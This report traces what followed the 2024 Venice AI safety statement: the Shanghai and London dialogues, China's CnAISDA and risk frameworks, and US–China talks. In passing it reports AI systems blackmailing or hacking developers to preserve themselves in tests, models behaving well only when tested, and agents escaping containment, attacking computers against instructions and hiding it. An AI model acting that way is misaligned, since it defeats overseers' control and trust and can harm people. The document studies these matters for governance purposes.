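# What followed from the 2024 Venice statement on AI safety: later dialogues, Chinese institutions, verification and US–China diplomacy

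## What did the Venice statement ask for?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings where senior scientists and governance experts, most of them from China and Western countries, discuss the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence, namely that people will use it to cause mass harm or that humans will lose control of it. Each meeting has ended in a signed statement. The third, held in Venice in September 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (the Venice statement). Further meetings followed in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

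Four scientists convened the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the non-profit Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which runs the meetings. According to the organisers' page, International Dialogues on AI Safety, SAIF takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Laboratory staff do attend the meetings, however, and some sign the statements.

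### The two meetings before Venice

The first dialogue met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The participants asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They also wanted "red lines", meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley. The statement does not specify what the red lines should be.

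SAIF held the second dialogue in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, this time with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group. The scientists agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials expressed "enthusiasm", but it names none of them and mentions no commitment.

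### Who met in Venice

That left enforcement, which the organisers made the theme of the third meeting. SAIF held it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, at the institute's Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The organisers' page and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) date the meeting to 5–8 September, but FAR.AI, the research non-profit that then housed SAIF, dates it to 6–8 September in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. All three describe a three-day event, which fits 6–8 September better; perhaps people arrived on the 5th.

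The International Dialogues on AI Safety page marks 33 people as signatories of the Venice statement. On the Chinese side, besides Yao and Zhang, they include:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs
- Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI
- Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu

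Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR. Western signatories included Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Robert Trager of Oxford and Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic. The list of signatories also includes the head of Singapore's AI safety institute and a senior official from the country's media and technology regulator, but nobody from the US government.

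On the second day, policymakers and other experts came to hear the proposals. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee that drafts AI standards. All three are also listed as signatories, so "scientists' statement" is a slightly loose description.

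### The three proposals

The signatories first credited governments for two intergovernmental summits that had produced shared principles and a first set of AI safety institutes (AISIs). These are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The signatories wrote that states should fund the institutes properly and also do much more.

The signatories first proposed that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and that these authorities write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of precautions: registration of models, disclosure of information about them, and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance that set off a response). Later, the body could also set standards for checking that members apply their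 own rules. States could enforce those standards on one another, for instance by letting only compliant countries or firms into their markets. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

The second proposal, a "safety assurance framework", would require developers to show their national authority that a system will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. The evidence required depends on an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing is enough below the threshold, but above it the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, as in other engineering fields where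 failure kills people, because they believed tests give only a coarse picture of what a model can do. For the most advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company, including its incentives and lines of accountability.

Independent auditors would check the developer's claims before deployment, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could also forbid deployment and additional training until outside experts had approved the safety case. Once the model was in use, monitoring would continue through automated checks of its behaviour, reports on where critical systems rely on AI, and a central database of incidents. If a model was operating in conditions that its safety case did not cover, software should shut it down safely. The signatories suggested that individual engineers owe the public a professional duty like that of doctors or lawyers. States could adopt different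 versions of the framework as long as they recognised each other's.

In the third proposal, on research, the signatories called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies. Verification here means methods that let an outsider check a claim about an AI system or a training run. At first, they would let a government confirm a developer's test results and see whether promised safeguards are in place. Eventually, one state might use them to check another's compliance or its declarations of large training runs. The statement lists audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods, but gives no further engineering detail.

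In the final text, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute and editor of its magazine *Noema*, contains a different version, in which the target is a third. The passage on safety cases also differs, so Gardels was probably working from an earlier draft. The 2023 statement had also used one third, both for developers' own research budgets and, as a minimum, for public funding. None of the published accounts explains why the final text left out the number. Zhang had suggested only 10% at a forum in Shanghai that July, so the conveners may not have agreed on a figure.

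Alongside the three proposals, the signatories asked states to treat safety as a field of academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". The proposals depend on this, since rival governments are unlikely to share incident reports or build verification tools together if they see safety research as part of the race. But safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures also make models more capable, and that others only work with very capable models. A government could therefore accept the principle and still withhold most of the safety work that matters. The paper suggests starting with the tools that are easiest to separate from capabilities, and passing sensitive results through trusted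 intermediaries.

Although detailed, the statement sets no deadline or numerical threshold and names no particular country. It says that the international community "should consider" the three processes. This lack of specifics probably made it easier for 33 people to sign, and it also makes it easy for later documents to look like responses to the statement.

### "Global public good"

The statement's title uses a term from economics, "global public good". A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from its benefits. A global public good has both properties across borders; Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It can be hard to get anyone to pay for such goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety technique costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five countries. Together they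 gain 20 by spending 10, but a country that pays alone spends 10 to get 4, so each would rather wait for another to do it. If all five wait, nobody develops the technique. Companies have the same incentive to wait, since they bear the cost of safety work and capture only part of the benefit.

Calling AI safety a global public good is thus an argument for joint funding and common rules, which is what the three proposals amount to. The argument is not conclusive, because if the technique were worth 12 to one large country, that country would pay for it without any treaty. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might sometimes do this for AI safety. They also worry that making safety everyone's duty can obscure the responsibility of the few states and firms that build the most advanced systems.

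The Ditchley signatories had already written in 2023 that "AI safety is a global public good". The Chinese version of that sentence used a weaker term, calling AI safety a common interest (共同利益) of the world, whereas the official Chinese text from Venice uses the economists' term, 全球公共产品. Between the two statements, in July 2024, a group of Chinese authors listed as Wang, Jia, Zhao and others released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It may have helped to settle the Chinese wording, or the translators may just have been more careful the second time. The report also used the phrase more broadly. In Blomquist and colleagues' comparison, the report treated the ability to govern AI as the shared good, whereas the Venice signatories had technical safety measures and verification in mind.

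Two joint statements came before Venice, and the first already used the phrase "global public good" and included a list of regulations. Gardels, writing in the co-host's magazine, was therefore wrong to call the Venice statement the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the AISIs, counts joint statements from all three dialogues.

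### What would count as influence

A claim that the Venice statement influenced a later document or institution can be based on an explicit citation, matching text, or the involvement of the same people.

An explicit citation is the best of these kinds of evidence. The Venice statement refers to the red lines of "the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" by name, so their source is clear. But a citation proves only that the writers knew the earlier text. Blomquist and colleagues cite the Venice statement at length, but Trager, one of the co-authors, had signed it. Testimony without a document is weaker still. The organisers' announcement quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policies and regulations. He was in a position to know, but he was also one of the conveners and named no policy or regulation.

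Similar wording in later texts is weaker evidence of the statement's influence because the ideas were already in circulation. In July 2024, two months before Venice, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI held a forum at the World AI Conference. Bengio called there for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms, Zhang for clear red lines, and Trager for international standards backed by a reporting regime. Later writers could have taken thresholds and red lines from that forum, from the Beijing statement or from the companies' voluntary safety policies, which the Venice signatories said they were building on. A match would be strong evidence only if it involved something specific to Venice, such as the global verification funds.

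The reappearance of the same people is the weakest evidence that the Venice statement influenced later events. Fu, Yao and Xue, for example, became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the association's origins further back, to worries among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, China's presence at the 2023 British summit and the creation of the first such institutes abroad. Fu, Yao and Xue were already prominent in Chinese AI policy before they signed the Venice statement, and their standing could explain both their invitations to the dialogue and their roles in the association.

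## What did the Shanghai and London dialogues keep, drop and add?

SAIF held two more dialogues after Venice, in Shanghai and London. Many of the same people signed the resulting statements, so the Venice proposals were more likely to survive there than elsewhere, but both statements dropped some of them. The Shanghai statement kept the red lines and the international body. The London statement mentioned neither and dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse.

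### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue was held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened there. SAIF's partners this time were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen. According to *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025), Bengio took part remotely. The resulting statement, the Shanghai Consensus, concerns human control of advanced AI and its alignment, meaning that it pursues what people intend it to.

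IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories. At least 18 had also signed in Venice, including Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton, Fu, Xue, Hadfield, Trager and Bowman. Three of the others, Heide, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, worked for SAIF itself. Most of the politicians and foreign officials from the Venice list did not sign, including Mary Robinson and both Singaporeans, and nobody signed from BAAI or Zhipu. New signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the American Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who also signed, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that evaluates AI systems, advises policymakers and helps set standards. Their participation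 brought the series a little closer to the people who write Chinese rules, though their signatures do not commit CAICT.

The signatories made three demands. First, they wanted developers to give safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. NetEase also lists third-party assessments, a way to switch a system off at any time and mandatory disclosure of risks. Second, they wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. NetEase describes a permanent body with oversight powers, which is stronger than the organisers' wording and probably an overstatement. Third, they wanted research into systems that are "safe by design", so that developers do not have to add safety to a finished product.

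Much of this continues the Venice programme. The duties on developers resemble the safety assurance framework, and the international body is a pared-down version of the one proposed in 2024. The word "verifiable" is new to the red lines. The Beijing statement had already ruled out systems that deceive their creators, for example, but this rule is hard to apply until somebody specifies which test to run and which result counts as a breach. An outsider would also need to have enough access to run the test or to trust whoever ran it.

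### From future danger to present evidence

In Venice, the signatories wrote about preparing "for a world where advanced AI systems pose catastrophic risks". They expected such systems within decades, and noted that many experts thought they were imminent. In Shanghai, they wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this sentence as the change from earlier statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI is not a neutral source, since its founder, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories, but the wording of the Venice statement supports this reading.

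In that sentence, "capability" means that a system can undermine its makers' controls, and "propensity" means that it tends to do so when it has the chance. A model that could disable its own monitoring but never tries is less worrying than one that tries in a tenth of tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the two as separate things to measure, and describes propensity research as the study of how often and why systems use such capabilities.

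The organisers say that the Shanghai Consensus contains several examples and case studies, but their summary names none of them. Other work from the same period gives some idea of what was known. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that systems under test conditions would hack or blackmail their developers to preserve themselves, though they were not yet capable enough to succeed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, published its own tests of 18 large models around the time of the conference. It looked for signs that the models had crossed red lines or early-warning thresholds in areas including strategic deception and self-replication.

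Findings like these come from situations that researchers built, often to provoke the behaviour. They show that a system can act this way, but are weaker evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. The signatories allow for this. In Gu's paraphrase, they argue from existing systems that have deceived their developers to a future in which AI more intelligent than humans escapes control or falls into the wrong hands.

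Deception also makes the signatories' demands harder to meet. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a good result is weak evidence of safety, and any red line that depends on such tests is harder to verify. The Venice signatories had wanted safety cases because they did not think tests were enough. In the summaries of the Shanghai Consensus, safe-by-design research takes over some of that role, since a design that ruled out deception would reduce the need to detect it. But nobody has yet built a highly capable general-purpose system that way, so this research cannot replace checks on the models that companies are releasing now.

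### The meetings with Chinese officials

After the technical sessions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. The organisers do not name the officials or executives or report any commitment from them, which was also the case after the Beijing dialogue in 2024.

Hinton met Chinese officials that week, on what appears to have been his first visit to China. Concordia AI reports that before WAIC he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao also attended, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the Shanghai Consensus, and Concordia AI lists the meeting separately from the dialogue, so it may have been unrelated to the presentation of the statement. During the conference Hinton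 also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attaches great importance to both. Hinton told Long that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both men, since he spoke about it in public all week, but the official accounts do not say which risks they discussed. The meetings are good evidence that prominent scientists from the series could reach the top of the Chinese system, but they give little reason to think that anyone there changed a policy as a result.

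A day after the dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang said at the opening of WAIC that humans should always control AI and that AI should be an international public good. The second phrase is close to the title of the Venice statement, but it is not good evidence of the statement's influence. Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech at the same conference in July 2024, two months before Venice. He was also describing AI itself as the public good, in connection with help for developing countries, whereas the Venice signatories meant AI safety.

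### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. SAIF organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs. All four conveners signed its statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the English text and an official Chinese translation.

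The subject shifted from what AI systems might do against their makers' wishes to what people might do with them. Without giving a probability, the signatories warned that, on current trends, "non-state actors" with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They pointed out that the most advanced AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and could finish in hours coding work that takes teams of experts weeks. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from harming society as a whole.

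Some of the measures they proposed against cyberattacks are ordinary defensive work, such as protecting hospitals and power grids, replacing old software and sharing information about threats across borders. They also proposed that each of the leading AI countries should be able to test frontier systems for dangerous cyber capabilities. Developers, they said, should give vetted defenders early access to new models so that the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. They also wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most capable models.

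The firmest proposal is that governments and developers agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment, and its release might be delayed. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to set these rules because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. A delay matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained system for anyone to download and cannot recall it. The statement leaves open who the parties to the compact would be, so it could be a treaty between states or a set of agreements between each government and its own companies.

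The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. To address it, they prioritised stronger safeguards in the models, restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities and data, government evaluation, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and better ways to detect and contain outbreaks. They proposed graded oversight, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, so that developers would not make the most consequential judgements alone.

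Unlike the Venice statement, the London statement names countries. It says that the leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. It limits that coordination to attacks by non-state actors and leaves out government cyber operations, which Washington and Beijing accuse each other of conducting. The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to a ministry might meet the English definition but is unlikely to meet the Chinese one.

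The translations also differ on the stakes, which are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Neither set of figures can be based on much calculation.

### The three statements compared

The table compares the statements. Its Shanghai column is based on summaries by the organisers, Concordia AI and NetEase, so "not mentioned" is weaker evidence of an omission there than in the other two columns.

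| Proposal | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | Brings national safety authorities together and ensures minimum precautions | Coordinates standards and verification | None; cross-border arrangements and work with bodies such as Interpol |
| Thresholds | Early-warning thresholds trigger stricter assurance | Not mentioned | Cyber capability thresholds trigger testing and delayed release |
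| Safety cases | Required above the thresholds | Not mentioned; evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring instead | None |
| Audits | Independent audits before deployment | Third-party assessments | No independent audits; governments evaluate models |
| Verification between states | Methods to be developed, eventually for checking other states' claims | Red lines should be verifiable; who checks whom is not specified | None |
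| Research funds | Global AI Safety and Verification Funds | Investment in safe-by-design research; no global fund mentioned | Government money for safety research and defence; no global fund |
| Emergency plans | Joint contingency plan for severe incidents | Not mentioned, apart from a means of switching systems off | Threat sharing and response capacity; no joint plan |
| Red lines | Developers must show that systems will not cross lines such as Beijing's | Global and verifiable | None |

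Thresholds are the Venice idea that the London statement best preserves, but it narrows what they require. Under the Venice statement, a developer whose system crossed a threshold had to argue that the whole system was safe, whereas under the London statement crossing one leads to a test for one kind of danger and perhaps a delay. The global verification funds, the proposal most specific to Venice, appear in neither the London statement nor the summaries of the Shanghai one. The London statement also omits the phrase "global public good", and its signatories speak of a "common threat".

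### Retreat, or a nearer danger?

One could read the London statement as a retreat. The Venice signatories had proposed institutions, but the London statement includes no international body, no safety case and no way for one state to check another. Loss of control, the theme of the Shanghai meeting, comes up only near the end, where the signatories say that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about larger risks ahead.

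But the London signatories did not withdraw anything. They had met to discuss AI-enabled attacks, and they called their cyber measures "necessary but not sufficient". On some points they went further than the Venice statement, under which the international community only "should consider" the proposals. The London statement's binding compact, one-year warning and naming of two governments are all harder to agree to than a request to consider proposals.

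Focusing on this danger may also have made agreement easier. Criminals who can shut down a power grid threaten both China and the United States, and each country can do much of the defensive work at home. A country that repairs its own hospitals' software gets most of the benefit itself, so it has less reason to wait for others to pay than it would with a true global public good. It also doesn't have to let a rival's inspectors into its laboratories.

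This argument works well for defence and less well for the release of models. Suppose American companies hold back a model because it has crossed a cyber threshold, and a Chinese company then publishes the weights of a similar one. Attackers everywhere can use the Chinese model, so the American delay achieves little. Each side would want to know that the other was running the tests and respecting the thresholds, which is the problem the Venice signatories wanted verification research to solve. To bind rival states, the legal compact needs something like the verification part of the Venice programme, which the London statement leaves out.

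Chinese and American experts were also able to discuss loss of control, despite its sensitivity. Three days after the London meeting ended, a delegation from an American think tank arrived in Shanghai for talks there and in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) describes loss of control as the shared focus of the trip and reports that the visitors found common ground. Xi Jinping then mentioned loss of control over AI in his speech at WAIC in July, for the first time as far as contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* know. They warn that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, since the party also seems to use the idea of human control more broadly, to mean preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

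So the wish for a subject on which rivals could agree only partly explains the London dialogue's focus on cyberattacks. The state of the technology in spring 2026 probably mattered at least as much. When models can break into every major operating system, computer scientists have enough reason to write about cyberattacks without a diplomatic one. "Retreat" is a fair description of what happened to the institutional proposals, but there is no sign that the signatories had stopped believing in them.

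Two of the most prominent Venice signatories soon returned to the older themes. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, describes AI agents from leading companies that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to instructions and altered their answers to hide it. The Shanghai signatories had worried about systems that evade control, and the London signatories about people who use AI to attack computers. The incidents Bengio described combine the two concerns, because the systems carried out the attacks themselves.

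In October about 400 researchers signed an open letter calling for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio both signed the letter, which also asks for AI breaches to be made public. The first Venice proposal included both an international body and incident reporting, but so many people had asked for them by 2026 that the overlap is weak evidence that the letter drew on Venice. The letter did not come out of another closed meeting, and SAIF does not seem to have held a sixth dialogue by early December 2026.

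## Did Venice shape China's AI safety institutions?

Venice probably had little to do with creating China's AI safety institutions. The main steps towards them came before September 2024, and the Chinese state had its own reasons for backing them. The statement may have affected some of the language Chinese experts used afterwards, and at least one group cited the meeting.

### The order of events

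The idea of a Chinese institute goes back to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found that these announcements made some of China's leading AI experts want a Chinese counterpart. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

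In July the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the country's domestic goals roughly once every five years. There it called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), and classed AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety laboratory that month. Xue Lan led the drafting of the working report on AI safety as a global public good, released in Shanghai the same month.

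Beijing's city government set up its own body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by Zeng, in September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting. On 9 September, the day after the meeting closed, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee must have finished nearly all the drafting before anyone signed the Venice statement, and the planning for the Beijing institute was probably nearly finished by then too.

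CnAISDA already had a name by then. In a speech at the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that a website with that Chinese name was also online that month, although it named no people or organisations.

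CnAISDA launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, five months after the Venice meeting. Singer and colleagues describe a debate in those months over the institute's form and leadership, with rival groups apparently bidding to lead it. The signatories could have used the Venice statement in that debate, but there is no record that they did. A simpler explanation for the launch is that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members and without China. DigiChina attributes China's exclusion at least partly to its lack of an institute, and CnAISDA launched three months later.

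### How CnAISDA works

CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last two answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Using a network spared the government from choosing among institutions that wanted the role. Canada, France and India had already organised their institutes in a similar way. The new city bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were not founding members.

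Its main task is to represent China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an AI Frontiers article in which Singer, Elmgren and Guest update their study.

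CnAISDA's tie to the state is unclear. Fu Ying wrote at the launch that it had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025. That month, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said that several institutions had established it "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the department behind CnAISDA. Huo's remark is consistent with that suggestion but does not confirm it.

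CnAISDA has none of the regulatory powers that the Venice signatories wanted national authorities to have, so if the Venice statement was the model, the Chinese government copied very little of it.

### The people and the launch document

Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng all signed the Venice statement and have links to CnAISDA. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua hosted CnAISDA's launch. Fu has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson but does not appear on its website.

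These four had many other sources for the same ideas. Zeng signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 and later served on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Yao and Xue co-wrote an article on extreme AI risks with Bengio and others that appeared in *Science* in May 2024. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen on a steering committee with Bengio and Russell. It is hard to credit any one meeting with what these people later did in Beijing.

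The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch is better evidence. One of its six proposals is for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice safety assurance framework also combined red lines with thresholds. Another proposal is that the world should be able to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which resembles the regime that the Venice signatories wanted in the longer term. The introduction also cites "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign that countries want to cooperate. It doesn't name them, but the IDAIS statements are obvious candidates.

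The Chinese version is weaker, however. It calls for early warnings about dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds. Neither version includes safety cases, mandatory audits or the global verification funds. The idea of thresholds was also already circulating before Venice. Signatories probably brought language from the dialogues into CnAISDA, but they left out most of the Venice programme.

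There is also one explicit citation of the Venice meeting. After TC260 released its framework, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for *China Information Security*, a journal overseen by a state cybersecurity body. They called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Hinton and from the Venice meeting, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Venice warnings had therefore reached specialists outside the dialogues who were writing for China's security establishment, but these researchers used them to interpret a framework that already existed.

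### Why the state agreed

The fullest account of CnAISDA's origins is a study by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They describe Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a policy for years and look for an opening. In this account, the experts encountered ideas about catastrophic risk at Bletchley and in international statements, then adapted them to a political system whose leaders cared more about economic growth. Singer and colleagues describe the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford, but never mention Venice.

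The government's motives were probably different. Singer and colleagues think it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global AI governance, and less out of concern about AI safety. The network's design supports this, since a government most worried about dangerous models at home would have had more use for a body that could test them. Many observers had expected such a body after the Third Plenum, but the three authors wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

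Singer and colleagues offer some evidence of influence in China from April 2025, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have been influencing the leadership's thinking. But the expert who briefed the Politburo, former Xi'an Jiaotong University president Zheng Nanning, is not among the CnAISDA leaders they name. In July Zheng warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken publicly about such risks. His warning shows that concern about them was not confined to the Venice signatories.

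An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says Chinese official thinking changed largely because the technology did, and partly because groups inside China raised the issue and got some traction with the leadership. That seems about right, though it is hard to check because China's political system is closed.

### The companies' commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed AI Safety Commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. CAICT asked them to report on their progress by March 2025 and referred them to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

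The Venice signatories would have approved of all this, but the Chinese commitments draw more on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Zhipu, signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The two texts are similar, differing mainly in that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds of critical risk. If the Chinese drafters had been working from the Venice statement, they would probably have kept the thresholds.

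CnAISDA released an updated version at WAIC in July 2025. Five more companies joined, bringing the total to 22 by Concordia AI's count. The new text added a promise to take part in international dialogue and a call for more assessment of misuse in high-risk settings, but it still did not define the frontier risks it was meant to prevent. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, which is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's count. Perhaps the organisers carried over the original 17 on their website without asking them to endorse the new text.

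The commitments are voluntary, and CAICT's published examples of how companies carry them out are generic. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

A closer match to the Venice text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It is a guide for developers of general-purpose models on how to identify severe risks, set thresholds, test for them and reduce them. It has red lines, and below them early-warning indicators, in these areas:

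- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

The laboratory applied these two levels in its tests of 18 models. The tests were an advance for China, where developers and laboratories had done little work on risks such as strategic deception.

The two levels work much like the Venice thresholds, and several of the areas overlap with the red lines from the Beijing dialogue. But at WAIC in July 2024, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had already proposed yellow lines for warning and red lines above them. He presented them as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should advance in proportion to capability. Companies abroad had also published similar frameworks. The most concrete foreign contribution is Inspect, a software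 tool from the British AI safety institute that the laboratory used to run evaluations.

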